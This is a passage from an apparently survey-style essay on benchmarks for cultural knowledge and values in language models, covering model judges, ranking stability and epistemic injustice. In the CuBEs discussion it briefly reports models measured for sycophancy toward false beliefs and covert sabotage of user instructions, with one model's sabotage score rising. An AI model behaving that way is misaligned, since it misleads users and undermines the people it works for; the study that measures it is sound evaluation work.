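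The judges' generous marking fits the circular problem well. Most of the criteria were deductions for specific errors, so a judge that missed an error gave too high a mark. The judges did worst on criteria that relied on unstated local knowledge. But only one person graded each answer, so some of the disagreement may come from the human graders. Abdoli and colleagues work for Perle AI, whose own network of experts supplied the human grades.

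*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) studied whether people in 12 countries judge AI behaviour differently. It covered six risky behaviours, including political bias and "delusional sycophancy", or encouraging a user's false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short scenes set in each country. In one Filipino scene, a user attributes an illness to *usog*, a folk explanation. The AI rejects this and names medical causes, but agrees to record a visit alongside the symptoms for a doctor. Annotators decided whether the AI had shown the behaviour, shown it partially or not shown it. Claude had also written a reason for each option.

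Five people from each of 12 countries labelled 31 scenes each, for a total of 1,860 labels. The scenes tested 11 underlying questions, such as whether practical help counts as endorsing a belief. All 12 countries had the same majority label on only one of these questions. People in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than the rest about scenes that invoked a stereotype.

Ayad and colleagues take this as evidence against a universal reference answer, but small panels would often disagree even if opinion were the same in every country. If opinion in each country split 60 to 40 between two labels, twelve panels of five would all have the same majority only about 1% of the time. With fifteen independent labels per country instead of five, the figure would be only about 6%. The scenes also differed between countries, so some of the disagreement may come from what Claude wrote.

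The team then compared four possible judges with the human majorities. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed most closely, scoring 0.633 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.631 and was much cheaper, so the team chose it. Its label matched the local majority's on 67.7% of scenes.

In the main experiment, the team tested 13 models with and without a cultural setting, and Gemini scored each behaviour from 1 (absent) to 10 (strongly present). Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for political bias fell from 8.78 when no country was specified to an average of 2.72 across the 12 countries. Kimi K2's score for covert sabotage on a user's instructions rose from 4.67 to 8.31. The tests without a country mostly involved American disputes between conservatives and progressives, while some of the tests with a country involved religion or colonial history.

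These shifts are large enough that scores from a test with no stated culture are a poor guide to scores in the other settings. Their cause is less clear, because a new setting can change the tested model's behaviour, make the scenario easier or change how the judge scores it. The team used Gemini 3 Flash to play the users and score the conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the scenarios. Models from both families were also among those tested. Abdoli and colleagues' rule against using a judge to score models from its own developer would have removed one possible source of bias, but not the gaps in the judge's knowledge of local norms.

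### A majority answer becomes an error report

Another approach is to train a judge on existing cultural benchmarks. Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *ExCAM* with nine benchmarks, including BLEND and CulturalBench. Their judge reads an instruction and a response, then lists and explains the cultural errors. The response loses one point for each minor error and five for each major error.

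To train the judge, the team assumed that the benchmarks' reference answers contained no cultural errors, because people had checked them in some way. They took examples of errors from the benchmarks' wrong options, which they counted as major by default, and had a language model insert mistakes into other texts. The trained judge detected whether a text contained an error with about 80% accuracy, more than ten percentage points above GPT-5. It usually beat its untrained version on benchmarks left out of its training, so it had learned more than individual benchmark answers. But this accuracy measures agreement with the benchmarks and the inserted errors, and can't show whether those are right.

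Leiter and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a cultural error favours national majorities in one respect. It includes misrepresenting "the most common opinion" when a model plays a role. In their example, the model answers a survey question as a Malaysian and picks "Not well at all", which the judge marks as an error because the most common answer in Malaysia was "Not too well".

This is reasonable if the instruction specifies a typical Malaysian, and Leiter and colleagues do ask for the most typical role in their survey items. But it's wrong if any Malaysian is allowed, since many Malaysians presumably gave the other answer. The judge can also catch the opposite fault, reporting an overgeneralisation when a text claims that no Germans like schnitzel.

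The imbalance can grow when one project reuses another's answers. If four of CulturalBench's five annotators select one option and three select another, the second becomes a wrong answer. A judge model trained on the benchmark may then learn to treat an answer that 60% of the annotators accepted as a major cultural error. Developers who use that judge to improve a model would not see the original votes.

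### Dividing culture into domains

Designers can choose questions systematically. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research paper, divides culture into what people produce, how they behave, and what they know and value. These three domains contain 13 topics, such as cuisines, rituals and beliefs, and each topic has narrower facets. Rituals, for example, include birth and death rites and worship.

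They also separate three abilities. A model must notice that a request depends on culture (sensing), work out which culture is relevant (scoping), and then respond with accurate, varied and appropriate content (fluency). For the festival question, a model might recognise that the answer depends on culture, wrongly assume that the user is American, and then describe Thanksgiving well. A single score would not show that the error was in scoping.

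A list like this makes omissions easier to find. Comparing it with BLEND shows that BLEND leaves out burial and prayer. It also shows that the framework has no topic for family, education or work, which make up half of BLEND's topics. Schools appear in the framework only as a kind of architectural space. Dev and colleagues call their list illustrative, so they could add the missing topics.

The team still chose the list of topics. It collected them from prominent machine-learning benchmarks, expanded the list with a language model, compared it with work in anthropology, sociology and linguistics, and had some of the paper's authors review the result. The social-science literature is a useful check, but the other inputs could easily carry over choices made in earlier benchmarks.

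Systematic sampling also requires deciding how much weight each topic gets. With equal weights, each of the 13 topics would supply about 8% of the questions everywhere. The Italians who wrote questions for CulturalBench gave food almost five times that share. Dev and colleagues themselves say that the importance of topics such as religion varies dramatically between cultures, which is an argument against equal weights.

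*CultureScope* (2025) is a benchmark of 44,100 questions generated from a scheme that Abdoli and colleagues describe as having 140 dimensions. Its material is distributed according to that scheme in every language. This helps with comparing languages, but it gave the people of each place little chance to show that they would divide culture up differently. Human experts checked the material for factual and logical errors, a check that can't reveal a missing dimension.

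### Avoiding masterpieces and tourist clichés

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), a group led from the University of Lisbon, prefer to leave culture undefined and constrain the questions instead. Their paper, *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, objects to encyclopaedic benchmarks because they test knowledge of novelists and Nobel laureates, whom any model can read about online. It also objects to BLEND, because questions about what people "usually" do invite stereotypes and because its shared templates can produce absurd questions, such as one about the main Thanksgiving dish in China.

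Their guidelines for question writers have three parts:

- The question should be short and factual, with one correct answer that isn't a list.
- The answer should be specific to the culture, known to anyone who grew up and went to school there, and based on information at least three years old.
- The question should sound natural in conversation, without naming the country. Ideally, ChatGPT and similar models should get it wrong, and the answer should differ from that of other countries with the same language.

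Nine students aged 19 to 25 wrote questions about Portugal under these rules, and a separate team checked them. The result, Tuguesice-PT, has 327 questions. For comparison, the group adapted 232 BLEND questions to Portugal.

Branco and colleagues then tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and Gervásio, a version tuned for European Portuguese. On Tuguesice-PT, Gervásio scored 39.8% and Llama 25.7%. On the BLEND questions, the gap was only 1.7 points. They conclude that their guidelines are better at distinguishing a model adapted to a culture from one that isn't. With the smaller versions of the two models, though, the gap on Tuguesice-PT was only five questions.

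Another of their results suggests a different reading of the gap between Llama and Gervásio. When they told the models to assume a Portuguese context, Llama rose to 63.3% and overtook Gervásio, which reached 60.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 35.8% to 77.7%. So the general models knew many of the answers but didn't assume that the questions were about Portugal. In Dev and colleagues' terms, the gap was mostly about scoping. Scoping is worth measuring because users seldom name their country, but it is different from cultural knowledge.

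The validation also somewhat favours the group's approach. Several of the researchers had helped build Gervásio, and a rule that ChatGPT should fail the questions makes low scores for general models more likely. Lower scores alone therefore can't show that the questions are better.

The guidelines rule out some bad choices, such as asking about Thanksgiving in China or copying the same question to sixteen places. But their model questions include ones about Portugal's first king, the year of the republican revolution and the number of World Cups its football team has won. These are not tourist clichés, but they look a lot like the encyclopaedic facts that the group wanted to avoid. Requiring one indisputable answer, as SimpleQA also does, pushes writers towards dates and names.

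The demand also excludes variation inside the country. Under the Lisbon rules, a question about a dish known only in the Azores would fail because not everyone who grew up in Portugal knows it. "What foods are eaten during festivals?" would fail too, because its answer is a list. Chiu and colleagues treat questions with several right answers as a strength, while Branco and colleagues see them as a source of stereotypes. The writers, nine students in their late teens and early twenties, choose the facts themselves instead of working from a researcher's list of topics, but the researchers still decide what kind of fact can count as culture.

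## How much do these choices change the results?

Branco and colleagues found that the ranking of two large models on their Portuguese questions reversed when the prompt told the models to assume a Portuguese context. Other researchers have tested such effects deliberately, keeping the models fixed and varying the questions, the format, the language or the weights.

A changed result can mean different things:

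- The scores may be noisy. They move with details that shouldn't matter, and averaging over more questions or formats reduces the problem.
- The scores may be skewed in a known direction. The same choice pushes them the same way each time, so more data of the same kind won't help, but readers can allow for the skew.
- The construct, meaning whatever the benchmark is meant to measure, may be undefined. Two conflicting results can then both be accurate, because they answer different questions.

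### Two models, three groups

Suppose a benchmark covers three groups of very different sizes, and two models get these shares of the questions right:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Weighted by population | Weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 80% | 15% | 5% | | |
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 40% | 81.5% | 60.0% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 65% | 77.8% | 71.7% |

Model A's population-weighted score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.05 × 40 = 81.5, which beats Model B. With equal weights, B wins by almost 12 points. More questions wouldn't resolve this disagreement, since the example has no noise. The population-weighted average estimates how often a randomly chosen person gets a correct answer, while the equal-weighted average estimates how well a model serves the average group. Someone has to decide which of these the benchmark should measure.

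A reversal like this is possible only if each model wins in at least one group. If B had been ahead in all three, no set of weights could have put A first. A benchmark that publishes its scores by group therefore lets readers check whether different weights could change the ranking.

*VULCA-Bench* (2026) tests models on images and text from several cultures. GPT-4o ranked third and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fourth on a subset balanced across seven cultures, and they swapped places on the full set of 7,410 items. But they were less than a point apart both times, well within the margin of error, so the swap is probably noise.

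### Counting reversed pairs

Kendall's tau (τ) is a common measure of how far two rankings agree. It takes every pair of models and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are exactly opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated. VULCA-Bench lists five models, which make ten pairs. One pair changed order, so τ = (9 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8. *Signal and Noise* (2025) converts τ into the share of pairs in the same order, which is easier to interpret. That share is (τ + 1) ÷ 2, or 90% here. Some studies use a variant, τ-b, that adjusts for ties.

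Kendall's tau has two weaknesses for this purpose. It counts a swap between near-tied models as heavily as any other, so a ranking of closely matched models can look unstable. It also doesn't reflect faults that all the models share. If every model scored 60 points lower on Ethiopia than on the United States, the two rankings could still be identical.

### The American questions in MMLU

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025), in *Global MMLU*, studied how cultural content affects model rankings on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions that developers often translate to test models in other languages. They had 200 annotators review 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each of 57 subjects, and mark whether a correct answer required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. One economics question, for example, concerns a "Mom & Pop"-owned business, an American expression for a small family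 firm.

The team called a question culturally sensitive if answering it required any of the three, and 28% of questions did. The share was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science, technology and mathematics. Among the culturally sensitive questions with a region tag, 84.9% concerned North America (64.5%) or Europe (20.4%). Translating a question about American voters into Yoruba does not change its subject.

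The 28% depends partly on the labelling rule. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 400 questions in a shorter version of Global MMLU and found that all the annotators agreed on the type of knowledge required for only 144. In that version, a question counts as culturally sensitive unless more than half of its annotators saw no need for culturally specific knowledge, so a tie is enough.

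Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on the culturally sensitive questions, on the remaining ones, and on the whole sample. They report that the rankings differed from the whole-sample ranking by an average of 7.3 positions on the sensitive questions and 3.7 on the rest. Their list of rank changes shows that each figure is a total over all 14 models, so the average model moved about half a place on the sensitive questions. No model moved more than three places in the 16 languages of their main comparison. A total shift of 7.3 means that roughly four to seven of the 91 pairs of models changed order, which gives a τ of about 0.84 to 0.92.

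The smaller shift on the remaining questions is also unsurprising, because they make up 72% of the sample with which the team compared them.

Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, fell on the sensitive questions in 11 of the 16 languages and rose in none. This could reflect a cultural weakness or the mix of subjects. Science, technology and mathematics make up a third of the whole sample but only 2.9% of the sensitive questions, so a model that is good at mathematics would fall even without a cultural weakness. The mix of questions also affected whether models scored higher on the sensitive questions than on the others. They did in the full version, but they scored lower in the short version, which has 200 of each.

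Thellmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with 29 models and equal numbers of sensitive and other questions. In English and five Nordic and Baltic languages, τ-b between the two rankings was 0.91 to 0.94, so about 95% to 97% of pairs of models kept their order. The rankings were very stable, but the models ranged from 0.36 billion to 123 billion parameters, and nearly any test would rank the largest above the smallest.

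MMLU's content has a large, well-documented skew towards the United States, but the skew has only a small effect on which models score highest. It probably matters little to someone choosing between models, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know how well a model serves Yoruba speakers, because most of the culturally sensitive questions aren't about anything Yoruba.

### When translated tests stop working

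Rankings were less stable when Thellmann and colleagues compared translated MMLU with tests written in the local language:

| Local test | Content | τ-b with translated MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 |
| NRK-Quiz | Norwegian broadcaster's quiz on culture, geography and current affairs | 0.85 |
| DanishCitizenTest | Danish citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 |
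| SwedishFacts | People and events specific to Sweden | 0.51 |

The five best models were the same on Skolprov and on translated MMLU. On SwedishFacts, only three of those five were in the top five, and about a quarter of all model pairs changed order.

Strong models tend to do well on everything, so the team also tested whether the translated score helped predict the local one after accounting for a model's size and reading ability in the language. It clearly did for Skolprov and NRK-Quiz, but it added nothing significant for SwedishFacts.

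Cultural content alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the team's labels mark about 86% of NRK-Quiz as culturally sensitive. SwedishFacts is also the only test in the study without multiple-choice options, so the format may have caused some of the disagreement. Still, calling a model "good in Swedish" could refer to medicine and mathematics in Swedish or to knowledge of Sweden, and the two rankings differ enough that it matters which is meant.

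### Formats that shouldn't matter

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether models' answers to value surveys change when questions are presented differently but keep the same meaning. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. For example, they listed the answers to a question about how important religion is in your life from "very important" to "not at all important" or in reverse, and asked the model to reply with either an option's number or its full text.

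They put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and used the spread of people's answers between 15 countries, a standard deviation of 0.114, as a yardstick. The changes in format often moved a model's answers further than that. This compares the effect of format with real differences between countries, although Oh and colleagues' summary suggests a comparison with the effect of cultural instructions in the prompt.

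National averages are close together, so the typical distance between countries is a fairly small unit of comparison. It is still the right one for any benchmark that reports which country a model resembles. If reversing a list of options can move a model further than that distance, testing it in one format isn't enough to determine which country it resembles.

In a second experiment, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite ends of Hofstede's dimensions. The researchers varied the rating scale, the model's role, and whether it gave reasons before rating. Asking for reasons shifted the ratings a great deal on long-term orientation but hardly at all on power distance. A hiring manager and a job applicant might reasonably want different things from a letter, so some of these changes aren't trivial, and the survey experiment is better evidence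 of noise.

How closely models matched people's answers also depended heavily on the prompt. When Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as a typical person from a given country, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt with examples cut that ratio to 1.94, which was still a poor match.

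The order of information also matters. In *DiSCo*, Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) adapted 304 BLEND questions so that each has four acceptable answers, each from a different culture. For breakfast, the options are eggs (labelled as the United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (the United Kingdom). One version of the prompt includes a fact about each option, for example that eggs are a popular breakfast in the United States.

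If order made no difference, models would choose the option matching the first fact 25% of the time. The six models chose it 28% to 42% of the time. When the researchers rotated the same four facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same culture in all four orders on 69% of questions, and GPT-5.4 Nano did so on 36%. A test that always listed the American fact first would have made GPT-5.4 Nano look much more American than it was. Rotating the order largely solves this problem but requires more runs.

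Rewording a prompt can reorder a whole model ranking. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Mizrahi and colleagues, who found that in 15 of 25 benchmark tasks, at least one pair of paraphrased prompts produced negatively correlated model rankings.

### What rotation doesn't remove

In the basic version of DiSCo, the prompt has no added facts or location, and the researchers rotated the options, so order effects should mostly cancel out. With no cultural preference, each of the 12 cultures would then get 8.3% of the choices. The United Kingdom got 18.2% and the United States 17.0%, while Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria got 3.0% each, with all six models leaning the same way.

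The direction of this skew is known, but its size is uncertain. The questions were in English, so a guess that the user is British or American isn't absurd. The labels are also rough, since a model that picks porridge because of its association with Scottish breakfasts counts as choosing West Java.

Arora and colleagues then told the models where the user was and asked for a locally appropriate choice. The models picked the option from the right culture 50% to 66% of the time. But the instruction helped most where the models already did well, so the gap between well-documented cultures, such as the United States and China, and poorly documented ones, such as Ethiopia and Assam, grew in every model. Adding a location to a benchmark's prompts may therefore raise the average score and widen the gap.

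The language of a question can also change whose perspective appears in the answer. For *When English Rewrites Local Knowledge* (2026), Hasan, Naswan and colleagues wrote 717 questions about Bengali culture in Bangla, had people translate them into English, and gave both versions to nine models. Two model judges then estimated how often an answer replaced something local with a more general or globally familiar alternative. These are the rates for three of the models without any supporting text:

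| | GPT judge, Bangla | GPT judge, English | Mistral judge, Bangla | Mistral judge, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 43% | 52% | 69% |
| Gemma 4 | 34% | 77% | 65% | 86% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 71% | 79% | 80% |

The rate was higher in English for all nine models under both judges, and this was also true when the models received a passage containing the answer. Noise is very unlikely to explain why all 36 comparisons went in the same direction.

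Estimates of the amount of substitution varied with the judge. For GPT-5.4's Bangla answers, the Mistral judge's estimate was more than twice the GPT judge's. A native Bengali evaluator, who checked the Bangla answers of two models, found more substitution than either judge. The rates also appear to cover only questions on which the model lacked the local knowledge, so the Bangla and English figures may be based on somewhat different questions.

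Some of the "substitutions" are just guesses. When asked for the name of a towel handmade by the weavers of Jugihat, GPT-5.4 answered "Jugihat gamcha" (*gamcha* is the word for the towel) instead of "Buti gamcha". The answer misses the local name, but it's a stretch to call that a global perspective.

The result seems to conflict with Veselovsky and colleagues' finding that models did better on Bengali questions when these were asked in English with the user's location stated. But their questions had two options, so a model only had to recognise the local answer, whereas here it had to produce one.

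Hasan and colleagues also measured how often answers relied on official or globally recognised institutions instead of local sources. When the models had the supporting passage, eight of the nine relied on such institutions more in English according to the Mistral judge, but eight of the nine did so less in English according to the GPT judge. Because the result reversed with the choice of judge, this part of the study doesn't establish whether this reliance is more common in English.

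### Results that are repeatable and still disagree

Khan and colleagues' clearest example of an undefined construct is the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between two outcomes and reported that it valued lives differently by nationality, placing Americans below Chinese people and Chinese people below Pakistanis. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another, for every pair of 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option every time.

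Khan and colleagues largely attribute the inequality to the forced choice. They may be right, but a model could also have learned to pick the neutral answer to sensitive questions while still leaning one way when it has to decide. The five-point scale measures what the model states when it can decline to choose, and the four-point scale measures which way it leans when it has to choose. Neither result is noisy, so a researcher has to decide which behaviour counts as valuing lives equally. The same decision arises in DiSCo, where every answer is acceptable.

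Hofstede's scales conflict with GLOBE's, and the choice of dimensions creates a similar problem. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by their scores on one or a few of Hofstede's dimensions, then compared these groups with the groups formed using all six. When they used few dimensions, the match was close to chance, both for people's scores and for those of models playing people from each country. A model that resembles Japan on one dimension may therefore not resemble it on the others. Better models wouldn't fix this, because the groupings in the human data also depend on which dimensions are used.

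Political rankings can be especially sensitive to the language of the test. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 40% to 50% of pairs of models changed order on economic or social ideology when the test moved from English to another language. This is a τ between 0 and 0.2, so the English ranking was almost no guide to the others. Some of the models were nearly tied, and their swaps may be noise. But some reversals persisted across different translations, including several in Spanish that all involved Mistral Large, so it makes little sense to rank those models against each other without naming the language.

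Didenko and colleagues found more stable results with GYROval, their benchmark based on the World Values Survey axes. They tested 20 models in four roles and on seven topics, and also tested 11 of them with a Russian translation and a second randomness setting. Under every change, the rankings agreed more than chance would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in all four roles on both axes.

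Scores changed a lot with the role a model was given. Models chose the secular or self-expressive option 80% of the time when judging somebody else's behaviour, and 57% of the time when acting on a user's behalf. Rankings in the middle also changed. Depending on its role, T-Lite, a Russian model, ranged from 19th to 4th on one axis, and gpt-oss-120b ranged from 4th to 18th on the other. A developer could trust GYROval to identify the models at the extremes, but not to choose between two in the middle.

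Stable rankings can also hide a fault in the test. Didenko and colleagues could automatically identify the secular or self-expressive option in 141 GYROval items. It came second in 129 of them, and the main experiment never swapped the order. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore look secular and self-expressive in every role, on every topic and in both languages. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but they have no record of its size.

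## When is a skewed benchmark an injustice?

GYROval's developers could correct its option order by swapping the options in half of the items, and nobody would say that the old order had wronged anyone. It is harder to say whether the American skew in MMLU, which remains after translation into Yoruba, wrongs anyone.

One diagnosis is that MMLU is a bad test for a model that Yoruba speakers will use, because its questions are a poor sample of what they need the model to know. The remedy is then a better sample. The other diagnosis is that Yoruba speakers have suffered an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. On this view, they were wronged because they know what a test for them should contain and nobody consulted them.

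The two diagnoses require different fixes. A team in California could write 500 accurate questions about Yoruba life from books and fix much of the sampling problem, but Yoruba speakers would still have had no say in what the test covers. A benchmark can also contain errors without any obvious injustice, such as the apparent Hausa mistranslation of BLEND's question about weekend activities.

Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, express epistemic injustice as a number:

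deficit = |ideal − actual|.

For a speaker, the ideal value is her reliability, and the actual value is the credibility she is given. Suppose an annotator from Assam is right about local food 90% of the time, but the project lead weights her answers as if she were right 60% of the time. The deficit is 0.3. It would also be 0.3 if the lead had copied the wrong figure from a spreadsheet. Quaresmini and colleagues count a deficit as an injustice only if it is systematic and caused by prejudice about identity, and they grant that the number doesn't capture the whole wrong. The number can point to a suspicious gap, but somebody still has to find out what caused it.

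### Disbelieved, or never asked

The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the standard account of these wrongs. Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer's prejudice leads him to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) takes its main example from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man with a disabled left arm, is accused of attacking a woman, but the evidence shows that her attacker led with his left fist. The all-white jury convicts him anyway because its members cannot bring themselves to believe him over a white accuser.

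The benchmark equivalent would be a project lead who discards an Assamese villager's answers because he thinks villagers are ignorant. The benchmark papers discussed so far report no such case. BLEND's multiple-choice version does reject minority answers, but it applies the same rule to every annotator.

Fricker also does not count honest mistakes as injustices, even careless ones. In her example, a philosopher discounts a man's view on ethics because a sloppy web search convinced her that he is a medic. The philosopher has made "a stupid mistake", but she has not wronged him as a knower. By this standard, a researcher who recruits only Americans without thinking about it has been careless but has not committed an injustice.

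Pre-emptive testimonial injustice is a closer match. As Lee explains in *Anticipatory Epistemic Injustice* (2021), Fricker uses this term for cases where nobody seeks a group's views because of prejudice against it. All eight of Pluralis's Hindi and Tamil raters in India were Hindu. The term would fit if the organisers had assumed that Muslims' views on what is offensive didn't matter, but not if they had looked for Muslim raters and found none in time, and the list of raters doesn't show which happened.

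Fricker also originally resisted treating credibility as something to share out equally. She held that a hearer should give each speaker as much credibility as the evidence warrants, and that believing one person doesn't use up a limited supply. But a design team has limited places. She later accepted a separate category of distributive epistemic injustice, an unfair distribution of epistemic goods and opportunities. An unequal say over a benchmark's categories seems to be mostly this kind of injustice, and it can arise without a prejudiced hearer.

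### Concepts that are missing or ignored

Fricker's other main type, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when a gap in a society's shared concepts prevents people from making sense of their own experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the example of postpartum depression. Before doctors recognised the condition, women who had it struggled to understand what was happening to them, and their husbands and doctors didn't take them seriously. The gap is an injustice only if it comes from a structural prejudice that kept the affected group from shaping the shared concepts, but no individual has to be at fault.

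A benchmark of offensive content might have categories for race and religion but none for caste. If a Dalit annotator, from the communities once called untouchable, objects to a model's answer about who may cook a festival meal, she has to file her objection under "religion" or "other". This resembles hermeneutical injustice, in which society lacks the concept a person needs to make sense of her experience. Here, though, she and millions of other people understand caste, and only the benchmark lacks the concept.

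*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) has a similar difficulty. It treats the mismatch between how much people use a language and how little of it exists online as a direct source of hermeneutical injustice. But people who speak a language every day usually have words for their experiences, even though the model lacks those words.

The philosopher Kristie Dotson's idea of contributory injustice fits the caste example better. As Catala explains in *Epistemic Injustice or Epistemic Oppression?* (2024), it arises when a less powerful group has developed the concepts it needs, but dominant groups refuse to adopt them. Since an oversight isn't a refusal, the example fits only if the designers knew about caste and still left it out.

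Dotson sorts epistemic exclusion into three orders, according to what would have to change:

- In first-order exclusion, people don't get the credibility they deserve. The designers could repair this by giving the Assamese annotator's answers their proper weight.
- In second-order exclusion, the shared concepts have a gap. Adding a category for caste would be a repair of this kind.
- In third-order exclusion, the whole system of knowledge is unsuited to what some people need. Concept Cartography's *third order epistemic exclusion* quotes the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who says that developing such a system further will not solve the problem.

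*Resisting Epistemic Oppression* adds that the first two orders come down to unequal social and political power, and that people can usually address them with the existing system's resources.

A possible third-order case is a community in which good advice about a marriage depends on what the elders decide after hearing both families. A test with stored answers can't represent that advice, however many questions it has, but a designer could accept "ask the elders" as the correct answer, which would be an ordinary repair. So it is hard to know in advance whether a benchmark needs extending or replacing.

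These distinctions also help explain how the case of Swedes differs from that of Yoruba speakers. Translated MMLU was a poor guide to what models know about Sweden, but few people would say this makes Swedes oppressed. Catala follows Fricker in separating incidental injustice, which stays within one area of life, from systematic injustice, which affects people across areas such as work, education and the courts. Incidental injustice can still do serious damage, but the same skew in a benchmark is worse for people who are already disbelieved in other areas of life.

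### "Epistemicide"

The sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos uses a stronger word, epistemicide, for the denial of colonised peoples' knowledge. In *Turning Towards the South*, an essay in Critical Muslim, he describes this denial as the other side of the destruction of those peoples. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) quotes his definition, "the murder of knowledge", and argues that AI can, at worst, be part of it.

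*Insidious by Design* (2026) applies the word "injustice" to what models leave out. Four models answered questions about economic development with standard checklists of governance, infrastructure and human capital. None engaged with *ujamaa*, the framework of Tanzania's first president, Julius Nyerere, or with the African Union's Agenda 2063. A benchmark whose reference answers came only from World Bank reports would reward this omission.

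Even so, a missing answer doesn't destroy the books or the people who know them. *Epistemicide*, a thesis on African epistemology, questions the use of its title term for quite different phenomena. Applying the term to a test that omits burial customs makes a fairly ordinary fault sound like the colonial violence Santos had in mind.

Two of Santos's other ideas fit benchmarks better. "Ignorant ignorance" means not knowing that one doesn't know, which describes a designer who cannot list what a set of topics omits. Santos also objects to a "dominant scale" on which some things count as global and the rest as merely local. For example, hamburgers and pizza became global foods, while feijoada, a Brazilian bean stew, remained a local speciality. BLEND's filter similarly keeps questions that apply everywhere and drops the one about Meskel.

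### Oppression without a villain

Branford and Kraft approach the subject through the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Young distinguished oppression, which limits people's ability to develop and express themselves, from domination, which shuts them out of decisions. She described five "faces" of oppression, and Branford and Kraft apply four of them to AI benchmarks:

- Exploitation is the steady transfer of some people's effort to other people's benefit. Academic researchers work to raise scores on tests whose terms others have set, and large companies are best placed to profit from the improvements.
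- Marginalisation keeps people out of useful participation. Labs with little computing power can't compete on leaderboards, and work on less widely used languages gets little attention.
- Powerlessness means taking part without authority over the terms. Annotators follow their clients' instructions, and users have to take rankings at face value.
- Cultural imperialism turns one group's outlook into the norm and makes others look deviant. Many researchers, for instance, came to rely on one automated tool, Perspective API, to decide what counts as toxic language.

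They mention the fifth face, violence, only in passing.

Cultural imperialism is the category most relevant to tests of culture. Branford and Kraft's extension of powerlessness to AI researchers is less convincing because, as they acknowledge, these researchers look like the skilled professionals whom Young's category excludes. A researcher whose benchmark gets few citations has much more freedom than an annotator who can't afford to refuse a job. Branford and Kraft leave out domination for lack of space, since covering it would require an account of the industry's political lobbying. Yet the question of who chooses a benchmark's categories seems to fit better under domination.

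Young's idea of structural injustice explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. Researchers collect exam questions in English because those are easy to find. Another team translates the questions because writing new ones costs more. A developer publishes the score because competitors do, and a journalist repeats it. Each step is defensible, but together they leave Yoruba speakers with a test that is mostly about other people.

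The philosopher Maeve McKeown calls a structural injustice "pure" if nobody could have prevented it. It is "avoidable" if powerful agents could change the structure but don't, as when rich states fail to end homelessness. It is "deliberate" if they maintain the structure for their own gain. Branford and Kraft place benchmarking in the avoidable category because, they argue, its harms can now be foreseen and large companies have the power to change the system. The joint language commitment, whose partners include several large model-makers, supports their claim that companies have this power.

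### From a benchmark to a deployed model

Much of the argument depends on a loop that Branford and Kraft propose, in which skewed benchmarks encourage developers to collect skewed training data, and that data produces biased models. The models then score well on the same benchmarks, which encourages people to deploy them.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 560 about the United States and 5 about Ethiopia. Raising a model's accuracy on the Ethiopian questions from 10% to 80% adds 3.5 correct answers, or 0.35 percentage points, to its total score. Raising its accuracy on the American questions from 80% to 82% adds 11.2 correct answers, or 1.12 points, so a developer who cared only about the total would buy American data.

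| Link in the loop | What supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Popular benchmarks favour Western content | Kraft and colleagues' counts and the regional labels in MMLU | Measured |
| Developers adjust models to raise scores | Accounts of tailoring to SWE-Bench, a coding test, and of Meta using different Llama 4 models for different benchmarks | Reported in particular cases, none about culture |
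| Developers therefore collect less data about poorly tested cultures | The cost of data | Inferred |
| The models then serve those cultures worse | Gaps like the one between the United States and Ethiopia in BLEND | The gap is measured; the cause is inferred |
| Good scores lead people to deploy the models | Companies' use of scores to choose models, and the EU AI Act's accuracy requirements for high-risk systems | Plausible, but without a measured link to cultural harm |

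The third link matters most but has the least evidence. Models learn mostly from English text, so they would probably know more about the United States than about Ethiopia even without benchmarks. A direct test would compare the data that developers bought before and after a regional benchmark became popular, but companies rarely publish these records. If the loop is strong, a widely used test such as IndQA should also draw effort towards India.

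### What erasure looks like

Even without proof of the loop, researchers can measure what is missing from models' output. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) borrows the concept of erasure from media studies and divides it into omission, which leaves a culture out, and simplification, which reduces it to a one-dimensional picture.

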